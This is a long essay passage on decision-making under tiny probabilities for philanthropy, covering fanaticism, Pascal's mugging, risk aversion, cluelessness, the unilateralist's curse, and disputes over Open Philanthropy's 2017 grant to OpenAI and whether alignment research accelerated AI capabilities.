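The view behind Pascal's decision is called fanaticism. It holds that for any good you could have for certain, and any probability above zero, some finite payoff is large enough that a chance of it at that probability is better. Maximizing expected value implies this whenever value has no upper limit. If the sure good is worth v and the probability is p, any payoff above v/p gives the gamble a higher expected value.

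*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows why fanaticism is hard to reject, even though rejecting it is most people's first reaction. In its example, you are dying and have a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, then to swap that one for 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the probability of getting it by only 0.1%.

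Each trade looks excellent, but after 693 of them your chance of getting anything is below one half. After 50,000 trades, you have a ticket for 10^50,000 years of life with less than a 1 in 10^21 chance of working, and you die that night when it fails.

There are only three ways to respond. You can accept that the last ticket is better than the first, which is fanaticism (Beckstead and Thomas call it recklessness). You can refuse one of the trades, however much the devil adds to the prize, which they call timidity. Or you can say that each ticket is better than the one before it but the last isn't better than the first, which means rejecting the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

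Timidity has strange consequences when the payoff was unlikely to begin with, though it sounds like common sense. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. An engineer changes it so that, when it works, it saves 10,000 people 99% of the time and 999 people the other 1%. That is clearly an improvement. She then changes the figures to 100,000 and 998, which is another improvement. After 1,000 such changes, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 lives and otherwise saves nobody. A timid theory can imply that the final machine is no better than the original, even though every change improved it.

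Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, goes further and accepts fanaticism. He argues that we shouldn't trust our intuitions here because people handle small probabilities badly. In one study, many respondents considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk.

Fanaticism also has serious drawbacks. The St Petersburg gamble pays 2 units of value with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possible prize contributes 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite, but every prize is finite. A fanatic who won any prize would therefore trade it for another play, and would know this before playing. Beckstead and Thomas show that there is a gamble of this kind for every fanatical theory, whether or not the theory uses expected value.

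A fanatic must also prefer any chance of an infinite payoff to any finite good. For example, Wilkinson compares spending $2,000 on bednets, which would save one life, with spending it on research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has a minuscule chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives in the distant future, and he concludes that it is the better choice. A donor who switches from malaria to AI because of the size of the payoff would need some other reason not to switch again to positronium research.

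### Ignoring small probabilities

The simplest response is to treat any probability below some threshold as zero. The philosopher Bradley Monton defended this approach in 2019, and it goes back to the eighteenth century. The naturalist Buffon suggested a threshold of one in 10,000, while Monton put his at about one in 2 quadrillion. Pascal could refuse the mugger under either threshold, but the choice matters greatly for a $1 million AI grant with a one in 10 million chance of preventing extinction. Buffon's threshold would make the grant worthless, while under Monton's it would count in full.

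The basic rule fails because people can divide outcomes as finely as they like. Suppose you are offered a 50% chance of ten happy years. Those years could go in 10 million slightly different ways, each with a probability of one in 20 million. With a threshold of one in a million, you would ignore all of them and conclude that the offer was worth nothing.

Beckstead and Thomas consider a better version, tail discounting, which ignores only the most extreme results at either end of the range, except to break ties. It avoids the problem of dividing up outcomes but makes the threshold absurdly important. A chance of creating 10^80 lives that is a trillionth of a percent below the threshold is no better than a chance of creating one life that is just above it. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version of the approach either gives fanatical answers or produces circular preferences.

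Groups that ignore small probabilities can also do badly. *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* describes the philosopher Petra Kosonen's argument that longtermism can hold even if we discount small probabilities, partly because of how discounting affects groups. Imagine that an asteroid is approaching and 10 million crews can each launch a missile with a one in 2 million chance of deflecting it. If every crew ignores chances below one in a million, nobody launches, even though the Earth would have a 99.3% chance of survival if they all did.

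### Bounded value and risk aversion

Another response is that value has an upper limit. If no future could be worth more than a million happy days to Pascal, the mugger's promise is worth at most a ten-billionth of a day. The drawback is that the right choice can then depend on people we can't affect.

Suppose a world with n happy people has a value of n / (n + 10 billion), which approaches 1 as n grows but never reaches it. A donor can either add 500 happy people for certain or take a one in 10 million chance of adding 8 billion.

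| People in unreachable galaxies | Value of adding 500 for certain | Expected value of the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 × 10^−8 | 4.4 × 10^−8 |
| 1 trillion | 4.9 × 10^−12 | 7.8 × 10^−12 |

The donor should choose the sure thing if the other galaxies are empty and the gamble if they are full, but whether distant galaxies are empty seems irrelevant to the donor's choice.

An upper limit on value doesn't prevent all long shots either. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians can't rule out that the past was terrible. If the past was good, the world's value is already near the limit, and further improvements hardly count. With such a limit, it may therefore be better for the citizens to choose a policy that helps a few people, and only if the past was terrible, than one that almost certainly helps everybody.

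The mugger can overcome ordinary risk aversion by raising his offer, since he can promise any number of happy days as easily as another. If the value of happy days rises with the square root of their number, Pascal needs 10^32 days instead of 10^16 before a one in 10 quadrillion chance of getting them is worth as much as his wallet. The philosopher Lara Buchak has a different theory, in which a risk-averse person gives less weight to the chance of a better outcome. If Pascal treats a probability p as though it were p², the mugger again has to promise 10^32 days.

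Only extreme risk aversion stops him, and it leads to bad choices in simple cases. Suppose a fair coin decides whether someone gets 10^10 years of happy life or an hour of misery. Someone whose utility is already close to its limit at 10^10 happy years would refuse to extend the happy life to 10^80 years if this added one second to the misery.

### Uncertainty about everything else

Tarsney proposed a solution based on stochastic dominance, a much weaker requirement than maximizing expected value. Under this principle, one option is better than another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of total value, and a higher chance of reaching some. The principle by itself doesn't rank a sure thing against a gamble, because the sure thing is more likely to achieve a modest result and the gamble is more likely to achieve a huge one.

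But an option's payoff adds to the value of everything else in the universe, which we know very little about. Suppose this background value follows a Cauchy distribution, which looks like a bell curve with very heavy tails, and has a 50% chance of lying within 100 units of zero. You can add 1 unit for certain, or take a 1% chance of adding a million. The table shows how much each option raises the chance that total value reaches a given target.

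| Target for total value | Sure unit | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| −300 | 0.03 percentage points | 0.10 percentage points |
| 0 | 0.32 percentage points | 0.50 percentage points |
| 300 | 0.03 percentage points | 0.90 percentage points |

The sure unit helps only when the background value falls less than 1 unit short of the target. When the gamble pays off, it reaches the target in almost every case where the background value alone would fall short. Whatever the target, the gamble is more likely to reach it, so the gamble dominates the sure unit.

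Wilkinson explains that a large enough prize always has this effect if the scale of the Cauchy distribution (100 here) is at least the sure payoff divided by the gamble's probability. A $1 million AI grant with a one in 10 million chance of success would dominate saving 200 lives from malaria if the background uncertainty had a scale of 2 billion lives. Tarsney argues that we are uncertain enough about the number of inhabited planets for many gambles with probabilities of one in a billion or higher to meet this condition.

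The principle may not leave people free to refuse the mugger, although seeming to do so was part of its appeal. It would rule out refusing if Pascal's background uncertainty were on a scale of 10 quadrillion happy days, or about 340 billion lifetimes of 80 years. That isn't obviously too much uncertainty for a universe with billions of galaxies.

Wilkinson uses the same mathematics to argue for fanaticism. Suppose you reject the gamble whenever you know the background value, and you are uncertain only about how well life went in the ancient Indus Valley. Stochastic dominance then requires you to take the gamble. Yet you know that if you spent years studying the Indus Valley, you would prefer the sure unit whatever you discovered. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than accepting fanaticism.

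However, fanatics have a similar problem. A fanatic with tickets for two separate St Petersburg gambles will want to swap the winnings from the first for the second ticket, whatever the first pays, although the two were equally good beforehand. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, examines Wilkinson's argument and a related one by Beckstead and Thomas, and finds that the general principles behind them also conflict with fanaticism. Every position in this debate requires giving up something that looks obvious, so a funder can't dismiss fanaticism as a simple mistake, but it also has no proof that it must be a fanatic.

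### When there is no expected value

In some cases there is no expected value to maximise. The Pasadena game pays 2 units with probability 1/2, costs 2 units with probability 1/4, pays 8/3 with probability 1/8, and continues with alternating gains and losses. Multiplying each result by its probability gives:

**1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − …**

In this order, the series sums to about 0.69. If you instead take one gain and then two losses each time, the same terms sum to about 0.35. Other orders can produce any total, and nothing about the game makes one order correct.

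*The unexpected value of the future* (Wilkinson, 2022) argues that the expected value of humanity's future may be undefined, like that of the Pasadena game. If there is any chance that somebody will one day play a Pasadena game with real value at stake, the future's expected value is undefined too. Wilkinson admits that we may be entitled to rule that out. His stronger argument concerns a period so far ahead that we have no evidence about particular events, when civilisation may exist in many separate clusters that can reproduce. He thinks the evidence we do have about that period supports a distribution with an undefined expected value.

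In that case, expected value can't rank any of our options, and the usual argument for longtermism gives us no reason to choose one over another. A natural fix is to compare options outcome by outcome. A game that always pays 1 unit more than the St Petersburg gamble is better by 1, even though both have infinite expected value. Wilkinson argues that existing fixes of this kind fail for the distributions we face, and he proposes a stronger one that would restore the argument for longtermism.

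In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman described a related problem in climate change and called his result the dismal theorem. Because data are limited, we are unsure how widely possible temperatures are spread, so the probability of warming falls only slowly as the warming becomes more extreme. In many economic models, the harm from losing income grows without limit as income approaches zero. Together, these assumptions can make the expected harm infinite, in which case society should give up almost anything to avoid the risk.

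To see how this happens, suppose a disaster has a 1/2 chance of leaving half of today's income, a 1/4 chance of leaving a quarter, a 1/8 chance of leaving an eighth, and so on. If the harm is 1 divided by the square of the share left, the expected harm is:

**(1/2 × 4) + (1/4 × 16) + (1/8 × 64) + … = 2 + 4 + 8 + …**

Outcomes that leave at least about a thousandth of today's income contribute about 2,000 to the total, and those that leave at least a millionth contribute about 2 million. The least likely outcomes add the most, so the total depends almost entirely on the lowest income included.

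William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only under special assumptions. If the harm had no limit, society would have to spend almost any amount to remove even a tiny chance of an asteroid wiping us out, and nobody thinks it should. The calculations by Jones and by Shulman and Thornley avoid this problem by giving each life a finite value and counting a limited number of people. The problem returns when a donor counts future generations without a limit.

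### Bankman-Fried's double-or-nothing bet

Risk neutrality can also lead to ruin through a series of bets with ordinary odds. In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a large donor to effective altruist causes, about an imaginary game. The game had a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying everything. Bankman-Fried said he would play, provided the new Earth was a real addition, and was willing to keep playing double or nothing.

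| Rounds | Chance that anything is left | Expected number of Earths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 1.02 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1.22 |
| 100 | 6 in 10^30 | 7.2 |

Each extra round raises the expected value by 2%, so a player who maximises expected value keeps playing until they lose everything, which is certain to happen eventually.

A donor betting money usually has a good reason to stop, because their second billion tends to do less good than their first. Someone who values wealth logarithmically would bet only 2% of it in each round. Being nearly risk-neutral makes more sense for a small donor, whose gains and losses hardly change a cause's budget, than for one who provides most of its funding.

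A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023 after FTX had taken billions of dollars from its customers. His fraud doesn't refute expected-value reasoning, because stealing deposits is wrong by most moral standards whatever the odds of paying them back, and an honest calculation would have included the customers' losses. The imaginary game is a good argument against complete risk neutrality, and would be even if he had never broken the law.

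### Is reducing AI risk a Pascalian bet?

Critics sometimes compare giving to AI safety with paying Pascal's mugger. Defenders reply that large stakes alone don't justify the comparison. MinibearRex, in *[SEQ RERUN] The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy*, summarises Yudkowsky as arguing that the size of the payoff isn't the mistake in Pascal's wager, and that a large payoff doesn't make the probability small. Most of the estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe described earlier are between a fraction of a percent and 10% or more, far higher than one in 10 quadrillion.

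Yudkowsky also rejects Pascalian arguments for his own cause. He has written that nobody should justify work on existential risk by multiplying a tiny probability by a huge impact. In his view, if one project has only a tiny chance of affecting humanity's fate, there should be another with a moderate chance, and the money should go to that one.

This answers the objection about the size of the danger, but not the objection that a single grant is very unlikely to prevent extinction. Even at the lowest price in the earlier comparison, a $1 million grant has only a one in 10 million chance of doing so. At the price implied by Jones's baseline, the chance is about one in 12 billion.

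But people often act on chances this small. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on Pascal's mugging compares work on existential risk with voting. Researchers estimated that an average American voter had about a one in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. If electing the better candidate would benefit each of 330 million Americans by $100, a vote for that candidate was worth $33 billion / 60 million = $550 to the country. Wearing a seat belt for a ten-mile drive also has less than a one in 10 million chance of saving your life.

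But we know much more about voting and seat belts than about grants for AI safety. Elections take place regularly, and enough votes are certain to win one, while nobody knows whether enough grants would make AI safe.

Yudkowsky's answer is to consider the whole effort. If a programme has a serious chance of success, each dollar will inevitably account for only a sliver of it, and there is nothing Pascalian about contributing. Whether the slivers add up depends on where the small probability comes from. Here are two ways in which a $1 million grant could have a one in 10 million chance of preventing extinction:

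- There is a 10% chance that money can help, and if it can, each grant has a one in a million chance of making the difference.
- There is a one in a million chance that money can help, and if it can, each grant has a 10% chance of making the difference.

Suppose that donors make 10,000 such grants, for a total of $10 billion. Their chance of preventing extinction is about 0.1% in the first case but stays at about one in a million in the second. Giving the mugger more wallets is like the second case, because if he has no magic powers, all the wallets are wasted.

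AI safety looks much more like the first case. Researchers can test methods on existing systems, and companies can adopt the ones that work. Someone would need great confidence to put the chance of money helping at only one in a million. Even so, a 0.1% chance of preventing extinction is small for $10 billion, and it relies on the lowest published price. At Jones's price, the same money would have only about a one in 1.2 million chance. Calling the programme Pascalian is unfair at the lowest price but much more reasonable at Jones's.

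Pooling also affects the argument that expected value works well only in the long run. Monton objects that one person doesn't live long enough for rare successes to average out. Wilkinson replies that many people make moral decisions, so the successes can average out across them. Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that all but the most risk-averse people would want to maximise expected value consistently over a long series of choices. That is a good reason for a large funder to accept a 10% chance of success, but a much weaker reason to accept a risk that concerns a single event, because humanity will not get thousands of independent attempts at surviving advanced AI.

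The pooling argument can also justify too much. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour imagines a mugger who wants Pascal to buy him a pint. The mugger's argument relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday action will affect it, rather than on magic. If a donor counts every such chance, almost anything can be presented as a way to save the future. AI grants therefore need evidence of a specific way they could help.

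### How attitudes to risk reorder causes

Since philosophers haven't settled how to treat risk, a funder can check whether its choice of causes depends on the answer. Laura Duffy's *How Can Risk Aversion Affect Your Cause Prioritization?* (Rethink Priorities, 2023) found that campaigns to free hens from cages did well under nearly every attitude to risk she considered. The ranking of work on existential risk varied much more. It was higher for people who most wanted to avoid the worst outcomes for the world, and lower for people who wanted to be confident that their own money would make a difference.

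The second attitude can reverse the ranking. Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of survival, and $1 million can either save 200 of the 8 billion people alive from malaria or raise the chance of survival by one in 10 million. The people saved from malaria benefit only if humanity survives. The table applies Buchak's theory in two ways, again treating a probability p as p².

| What the donor evaluates | Malaria grant | AI grant |
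|---|---|---|
| Expected lives, with no risk aversion | 180 | 800 |
| The state of the world, with risk aversion | 162 | 1,440 |
| The difference the grant makes, with risk aversion | 162 | 0.00008 |

Risk aversion about the state of the world doubles the AI grant's advantage, because the grant works like insurance against the worst outcome, but risk aversion about the grant's own effect makes it almost worthless. People who disagree about whether a cautious donor should fund work on AI may have different kinds of caution in mind.

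A donor's wish to know that they personally helped is understandable, but it is mainly about the donor. People at risk from AI have no reason to care whose grant saved them. If every donor insists on a noticeable personal effect, they may all decline to fund an effort that would have succeeded with their support, like the crews who don't launch their missiles at the asteroid.

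## Bets that can make things worse

When a grant fails, the donor usually loses only money and time. But some grants do harm, and a funder looking for enormous successes will often work in fields where enormous harm is also possible.

### Losses without a floor

*High-risk high-reward philanthropy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the lessons of venture capital to giving. The best funds lose money on more of their deals than some less successful funds, but they make up for it with big successes that return about 70 times the investment, compared with 20 times for average funds. A commenter objected that a company is hardly ever worth less than nothing to its shareholders, however much damage it does, while a grant can raise the chance of a catastrophe.

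Suppose a company has an even chance of creating $100 million of value or causing $100 million of damage that it can't pay for. Its shareholders get either $100 million or nothing, so their stake is worth $50 million, but the expected value for the world is zero. If both figures were ten times larger, the stake would be worth $500 million and the world would still gain nothing on average. Investors can therefore profit when the possible gain and the possible damage grow together, but a donor who cares about everyone affected has no reason to prefer the larger bet.

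Even a small chance of harm can cancel a good bet. Karnofsky's risky grant had a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths. If it also had a 1% chance of causing 50,000, its expected value would be:

**(0.10 × 5,000) − (0.01 × 50,000) = 0**

A funder that made 20 such grants would have an 82% chance of never seeing the harm, so its record would probably look spotless.

Ranking projects by their best case can make the problem worse. A rival project might have a 10% chance of preventing 20,000 deaths and a 5% chance of causing 50,000. Its best case is four times as good as the other project's, but on average it would cause 500 more deaths than it prevents. To rank them correctly, a funder has to count the worst case when calculating each project's average effect. Karnofsky used the worst case mainly as a guide to how cautious to be.

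A funder may not know whether a grant lowers or raises the risk from AI. At the lowest price quoted earlier, a $1 million AI grant saves 800 present lives in expectation, compared with about 200 for GiveWell's programmes. The table shows how the figure of 800 changes when the grant might raise the risk instead.

| Chance that the grant helps | Expected lives saved, if the possible harm equals the benefit | Expected lives saved, if the possible harm is twice the benefit |
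|---|---|---|
| 100% | 800 | 800 |
| 90% | 640 | 560 |
| 75% | 400 | 200 |
| 62.5% | 200 | −100 |
| 50% | 0 | −400 |

If the AI grant's possible harm and benefit are equally large, a donor who counts only present people should prefer GiveWell's programmes unless the grant is more than 62.5% likely to help. Counting future generations lowers that threshold to just over 50%. But it multiplies the harm as well as the benefit, so it can't justify a grant that does more harm than good on average.

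### The OpenAI grant

The best-known dispute of this kind is about Open Philanthropy's March 2017 grant to OpenAI, which was still a nonprofit and worked mostly on making AI more capable. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed a broader partnership instead. Open Philanthropy would give $30 million over three years for general support, and Karnofsky would join the board, where he and one other member would oversee safety and governance. Open Philanthropy received no shares. It expected the money to do some good by itself, but said the case for the grant depended on the partnership.

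Open Philanthropy wanted to work closely with an organisation that was trying to build transformative AI, did leading research and employed top researchers. It thought only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly qualified. If transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that worked only on safety. A close relationship would help Open Philanthropy respond to events it couldn't predict. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to encourage policy analysis, basic research and work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend). Open Philanthropy said it was willing to "invest a lot for a relatively small chance of very large impact".

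Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. In 2016, Karnofsky had warned that institutions racing to deploy powerful AI might take too few precautions. But when Open Philanthropy explained the grant, it didn't discuss the possibility that its money would speed up such a race.

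In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm and accepted $1 billion from Microsoft. The Amodeis later left with several colleagues to start Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main rivals. Karnofsky gave up his board seat in 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest because of his wife's role at Anthropic, which he joined in 2025. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst, joined OpenAI's board after he left it. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, and competitors hurried to catch up. A year later the board, including Toner, fired OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave, and Toner left the board.

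The board seat therefore didn't give safety advocates lasting control. They may still have influenced decisions while Karnofsky held it.

### Did the grant speed up AI?

Soon after the grant, Hoffman (2017) argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that the endorsement of a prominent safety funder was more valuable to OpenAI than the money. By his count, the OpenAI grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. In October 2017, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI an eighth as much, $3.75 million over three years (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, 2017).

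Open Philanthropy's $30 million may also have mattered more than it seemed to at the time. It was 3% of the $1 billion that donors had pledged to OpenAI, but it would be about 23% of the $133 million in donations that TechCrunch later reported OpenAI had received.

Moskovitz, who funded the grant with Tuna, defended it on the Effective Altruism Forum. He was effectively certain that OpenAI would have started without it. He thought OpenAI would most likely have raised money from investors and created its for-profit arm sooner, or received more from its other donors. He hoped that taking part had slowed AI progress, and doubted that it had added to the acceleration. He said that Karnofsky, as a board member, had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but that legal restrictions might limit what anyone could disclose about what the board seat achieved.

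Another participant in the discussion compared AI research to drawing balls from an urn at $1 million a draw, with perhaps a 1% chance each time of a result impressive enough to attract major investors. At those odds, $133 million gives a 74% chance of at least one such result, and $103 million, the total without the grant, gives 64%. The grant would have raised OpenAI's chances by ten percentage points, unless somebody else would have replaced the money. Moskovitz replied that investors also fund AI companies on smaller signs of progress.

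In a later interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Karnofsky accepted that faster AI progress is bad, all else equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had also done good things and set important precedents.

A funder can't dismiss the risk of accelerating AI merely because the likely change in timing is small. Suppose each extra year of preparation would lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point, or 100 basis points (an invented figure). At $1 billion per basis point, $30 million of ordinary safety grants removes 0.03 basis points of risk. Bringing advanced AI forward by less than three hours would cancel that. This comparison could overstate the danger, because an extra year might lower the risk by far less than a percentage point, and Open Philanthropy hoped the partnership would achieve much more than ordinary grants.

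Several kinds of evidence could narrow the disagreement. Correspondence with other donors in 2017 might show whether anyone was ready to replace the $30 million. Board records might show whether Karnofsky changed any important decision. Evidence about rivals' plans would also help. Google had announced a conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021, and if it was close to releasing a similar product, OpenAI probably brought the race forward by months rather than years, though none of this evidence would settle how much an extra month is worth.

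Both sides also need to judge benefits and harms by the same standard. If rivals would soon have made the same advances anyway, they might also have developed some of the same safety methods. A defender who argues that the race was inevitable therefore can't give the grant full credit for every improvement in safety.

### Ngo's charge against alignment research

The dispute has since widened from one grant to a whole field. Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, argues in *What just happened?* (2026) that alignment researchers set out to advance safety faster than capabilities but ended up doing much to advance capabilities. He includes himself in the criticism.

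His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. Christiano, Amodei and other safety researchers helped develop it, partly as a step towards supervising systems more capable than humans. It also made language models much more useful. OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Some alignment researchers also worked on WebGPT, a direct predecessor of ChatGPT that used the internet to answer questions, because they hoped access to sources would make a model more honest.

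Ngo finds the same pattern at other companies. Amodei justified building larger models at OpenAI partly by saying that safety research needed them. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, moved from OpenAI to DeepMind and helped start work on its first large language model. Anthropic's first paper presented building a general language assistant as a way to study alignment.

Some researchers defended faster progress by warning of an "overhang". They argued that if people held AI back while chips kept improving, somebody might later use the accumulated computing power to make a sudden and more dangerous jump. Ngo replies that researchers used this argument for whichever part of AI they wanted to speed up, and assumed that something else would limit progress later. Investment in chips then also grew enormously, which weakened the limit they were counting on.

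Christiano has argued that human feedback mattered less to ChatGPT than critics think, because training on examples of good conversations would have had a very similar effect. OpenAI's comparison with GPT-3 is evidence against this, though the researcher Beth Barnes points out that the model may have learned the tastes of the particular people who rated it.

Sam Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, accepted many of Ngo's examples in a reply, but not the conclusion. Customers want systems that do what they ask, so almost any progress on alignment will make AI easier to sell. To show that the research did harm overall, Ngo would also have to show that its benefits were close to zero. Marks thinks they weren't. For example, today's systems could be causing far more damage than they are, and people can still monitor much of their reasoning because the systems write it out in ordinary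 language. He agreed that the overhang arguments look weak in retrospect.

Ngo attributes many of those good outcomes to luck and says he can't reliably judge whether accelerating AI was bad for the world. He is more confident that nobody should give great power to people who repeatedly get the opposite of what they set out to achieve and never hold one another to account. Another commenter objected that people who always expected some acceleration, and thought other benefits would outweigh it, haven't necessarily failed by their own standards. That is a fair objection to calling the whole field a failure, but it doesn't show that the benefits outweighed the acceleration.

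The researcher Jan Kulveit reports that in early 2023 his group in Prague discussed several ways to make language models more capable and chose not to publish them. The group got almost no credit for this and had trouble raising money and keeping staff, though its funding has since improved. A funder that looks for visible successes will tend to overlook people who prevented harm by choosing not to act.

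### The most optimistic funder

Even if most funders reject a dangerous project, one may still fund it. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. It arises when several well-meaning people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each relies on their own judgement.

Suppose that a project does harm, with a true value of −1, and that each funder's estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. Any one funder has only a 16% chance of thinking the project worthwhile. But if one funder is enough, the chance that the project goes ahead rises quickly with the number who consider it:

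| Funders who consider the project | Chance that at least one funds it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 30 | 99% |

This is the optimizer's curse in another form, because a project with many possible funders tends to find one that overestimates it.

Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that people in this position give some weight to what the others would decide. If the ten funders acted only when at least six approved, the chance of the harmful project going ahead would fall from 82% to about 0.2%. But the rule conflicts with Karnofsky's advice to look for ideas that other funders have missed. If only one of the ten knows enough to recognise a hit, a majority vote will reject it. The rule therefore makes most sense when the possible harm is large, hard to reverse and shared by everyone, and there is little reason to use it when the only danger is that the donor wastes money.

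### When nobody can tell good from harm

All these calculations assume that a funder can put some probability on a grant doing harm. The philosopher Hilary Greaves questioned this assumption in her 2016 paper *Cluelessness*. She began with a fairly easy problem. Helping someone across the road slightly changes the traffic, which may change who meets whom and which children people have for centuries afterwards. But we have no more reason to expect those effects to be good than bad, so we can treat them as cancelling out.

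Cases are harder when we have specific reasons to expect large effects, both good and bad, and no good way to weigh them. Alignment research, for example, may make AI safer, but it may also make AI more profitable and bring it sooner. Suppose the evidence allows any probability between 40% and 80% that the $1 million grant helps, and gives no reason to prefer one figure to another. If the possible harm and benefit are equal, the grant saves between −160 and 480 lives in expectation. A funder with only that range can't tell whether the grant is better than doing nothing.

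Anthony DiGiovanni argued in a 2025 series of essays that the problem is deeper, because we haven't thought of many of the outcomes that matter. He calls this unawareness. A funder considering the OpenAI grant in March 2017 could have listed "OpenAI makes faster progress" as a danger. It could hardly have foreseen that a safety technique would help turn a language model into one of the fastest-growing products in history. The funder could notice if a listed outcome had no probability, but nothing in its calculation would show that an outcome was missing from the list.

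One reply is that we have to act anyway, so we should use our best single estimate. If a funder thinks 60% is the most reasonable figure, it can use 60%. DiGiovanni answers that such a figure may be arbitrary. If an equally careful person could just as reasonably choose 45%, the decision depends on a number that the evidence doesn't support.

Others recommend actions that seem useful in many different futures, such as preventing extinction or helping people make better decisions later. The case for these is stronger than for most, since survivors can correct mistakes. But they still need a method that works, and a programme to prevent extinction might also speed up AI.

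A third proposal, called bracketing, is to set aside the effects we are clueless about and choose based on the rest. This would probably favour malaria programmes, whose direct benefits are much clearer than those of AI grants. But it is hard to explain why a donor who cares equally about everyone should be allowed to ignore what could be the largest effects of a decision.

Malaria grants, like AI grants, have unpredictable effects on the distant future, and so does keeping the money. Cluelessness therefore doesn't by itself make AI a worse cause than malaria. If donors care about all of those effects equally, cluelessness casts doubt on every ranking of causes.

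### Safeguards and what they cost

In 2016 Karnofsky planned to consult widely before making major grants in AI and to involve people with strong technical knowledge. He also preferred work that would be useful in many scenarios. Consultation can reveal harms that a funder has missed, but it takes time, and experts may share the funder's mistakes or reject an unusual idea because it is unfamiliar. Open Philanthropy consulted technical advisers, AI labs and safety organisations about the OpenAI grant, but people still dispute the decision nearly ten years later. Preferring broadly useful work means giving up projects that would be extremely valuable in one particular future.

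A funder can also pay for specific safety projects only, instead of a whole company. This makes it harder for the company to spend the grant on an AI race, though it may just shift its own money from safety work to the race. With such a restriction in 2017, Open Philanthropy might not have gotten the board seat, which was the part of the deal it valued most.

Another safeguard is to avoid providing too much of an organisation's budget. Open Philanthropy worried that a grantee might become accountable mainly to its funder, and was comfortable funding OpenAI partly because OpenAI had other sources of money. But this rule favours organisations that already have rich supporters over small, neglected ones, where hits may be easier to find.

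Ngo suggests that people who make risky decisions should publicly name the beliefs behind those decisions, and later say whether those beliefs turned out to be wrong. This takes little effort and would make it harder to keep inventing new justifications. But a funder may then avoid bets it would be embarrassed to explain, which is why Karnofsky relaxed the demand for full public justification.

Whether a safeguard is worth using depends on how bad the worst case is. Suppose a funder considers 100 grants, each with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths. Ten of them also have a 5% chance of causing a disaster. A review would stop eight of those ten, but also nine of the 90 safe grants.

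| Deaths in each disaster | Expected deaths prevented, no review | Expected deaths prevented, with review |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 40,000 | 39,500 |
| 50,000 | 25,000 | 36,500 |

With the smaller disaster, the review does slightly more harm than good, because the hits it loses outweigh the harm it prevents. With the larger one, it raises the expected good by nearly half. A funder should therefore save its slowest and strictest checks for grants that could do very serious harm.

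## How funders decide, and what their record shows

A funder that ranked every cause on a single scale could end up giving all its money to the cause with the largest estimated impact. If it counted 10^24 future lives, a rough guess about AI would outweigh everything it knew about malaria. Coefficient Giving avoids this by dividing its money among several moral outlooks before it compares grants.

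### Worldview diversification

Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* names four of these outlooks, or worldviews. One favours measurable improvements in health and income, often for the world's poorest people. The others focus on preventing global catastrophes, speeding up science and technology, and helping animals as well as humans. The funder divides its money according to how credible it finds each worldview, without a precise formula.

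Coefficient Giving could instead back its best guess, but it acknowledged in its original 2016 essay that this would mean working only on animals, only on global catastrophes, or only on some other single area. On the current page, it accepts that philanthropists can take bigger risks than investors because a bad bet can't bankrupt them, so hedging alone doesn't justify spreading its money across areas.

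The main justification for splitting money between worldviews is that they may have no common scale. Someone who gives animal suffering even a little weight may think campaigns for farm animals do far more good than malaria programmes, while someone who gives it none will think the campaigns worthless, and no experiment can settle who is right. Diminishing returns also favour spreading the money, because the best grants under any one worldview run out.

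Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, objects that the division still implies an exchange rate between one kind of good and another, and that this rate may depend on which team negotiates best. Suppose the last $1 million in the health budget saves 200 lives, and the last $1 million in the animal budget frees 10 million hens from cages. The funder is then treating saving one life as worth freeing 50,000 hens. If freeing hens becomes five times as expensive and the budgets stay the same, that figure falls to 10,000, even though nobody's view of how much hens matter has changed. Sempere suspects that a funder would do better to start by deciding how much it values each outcome.

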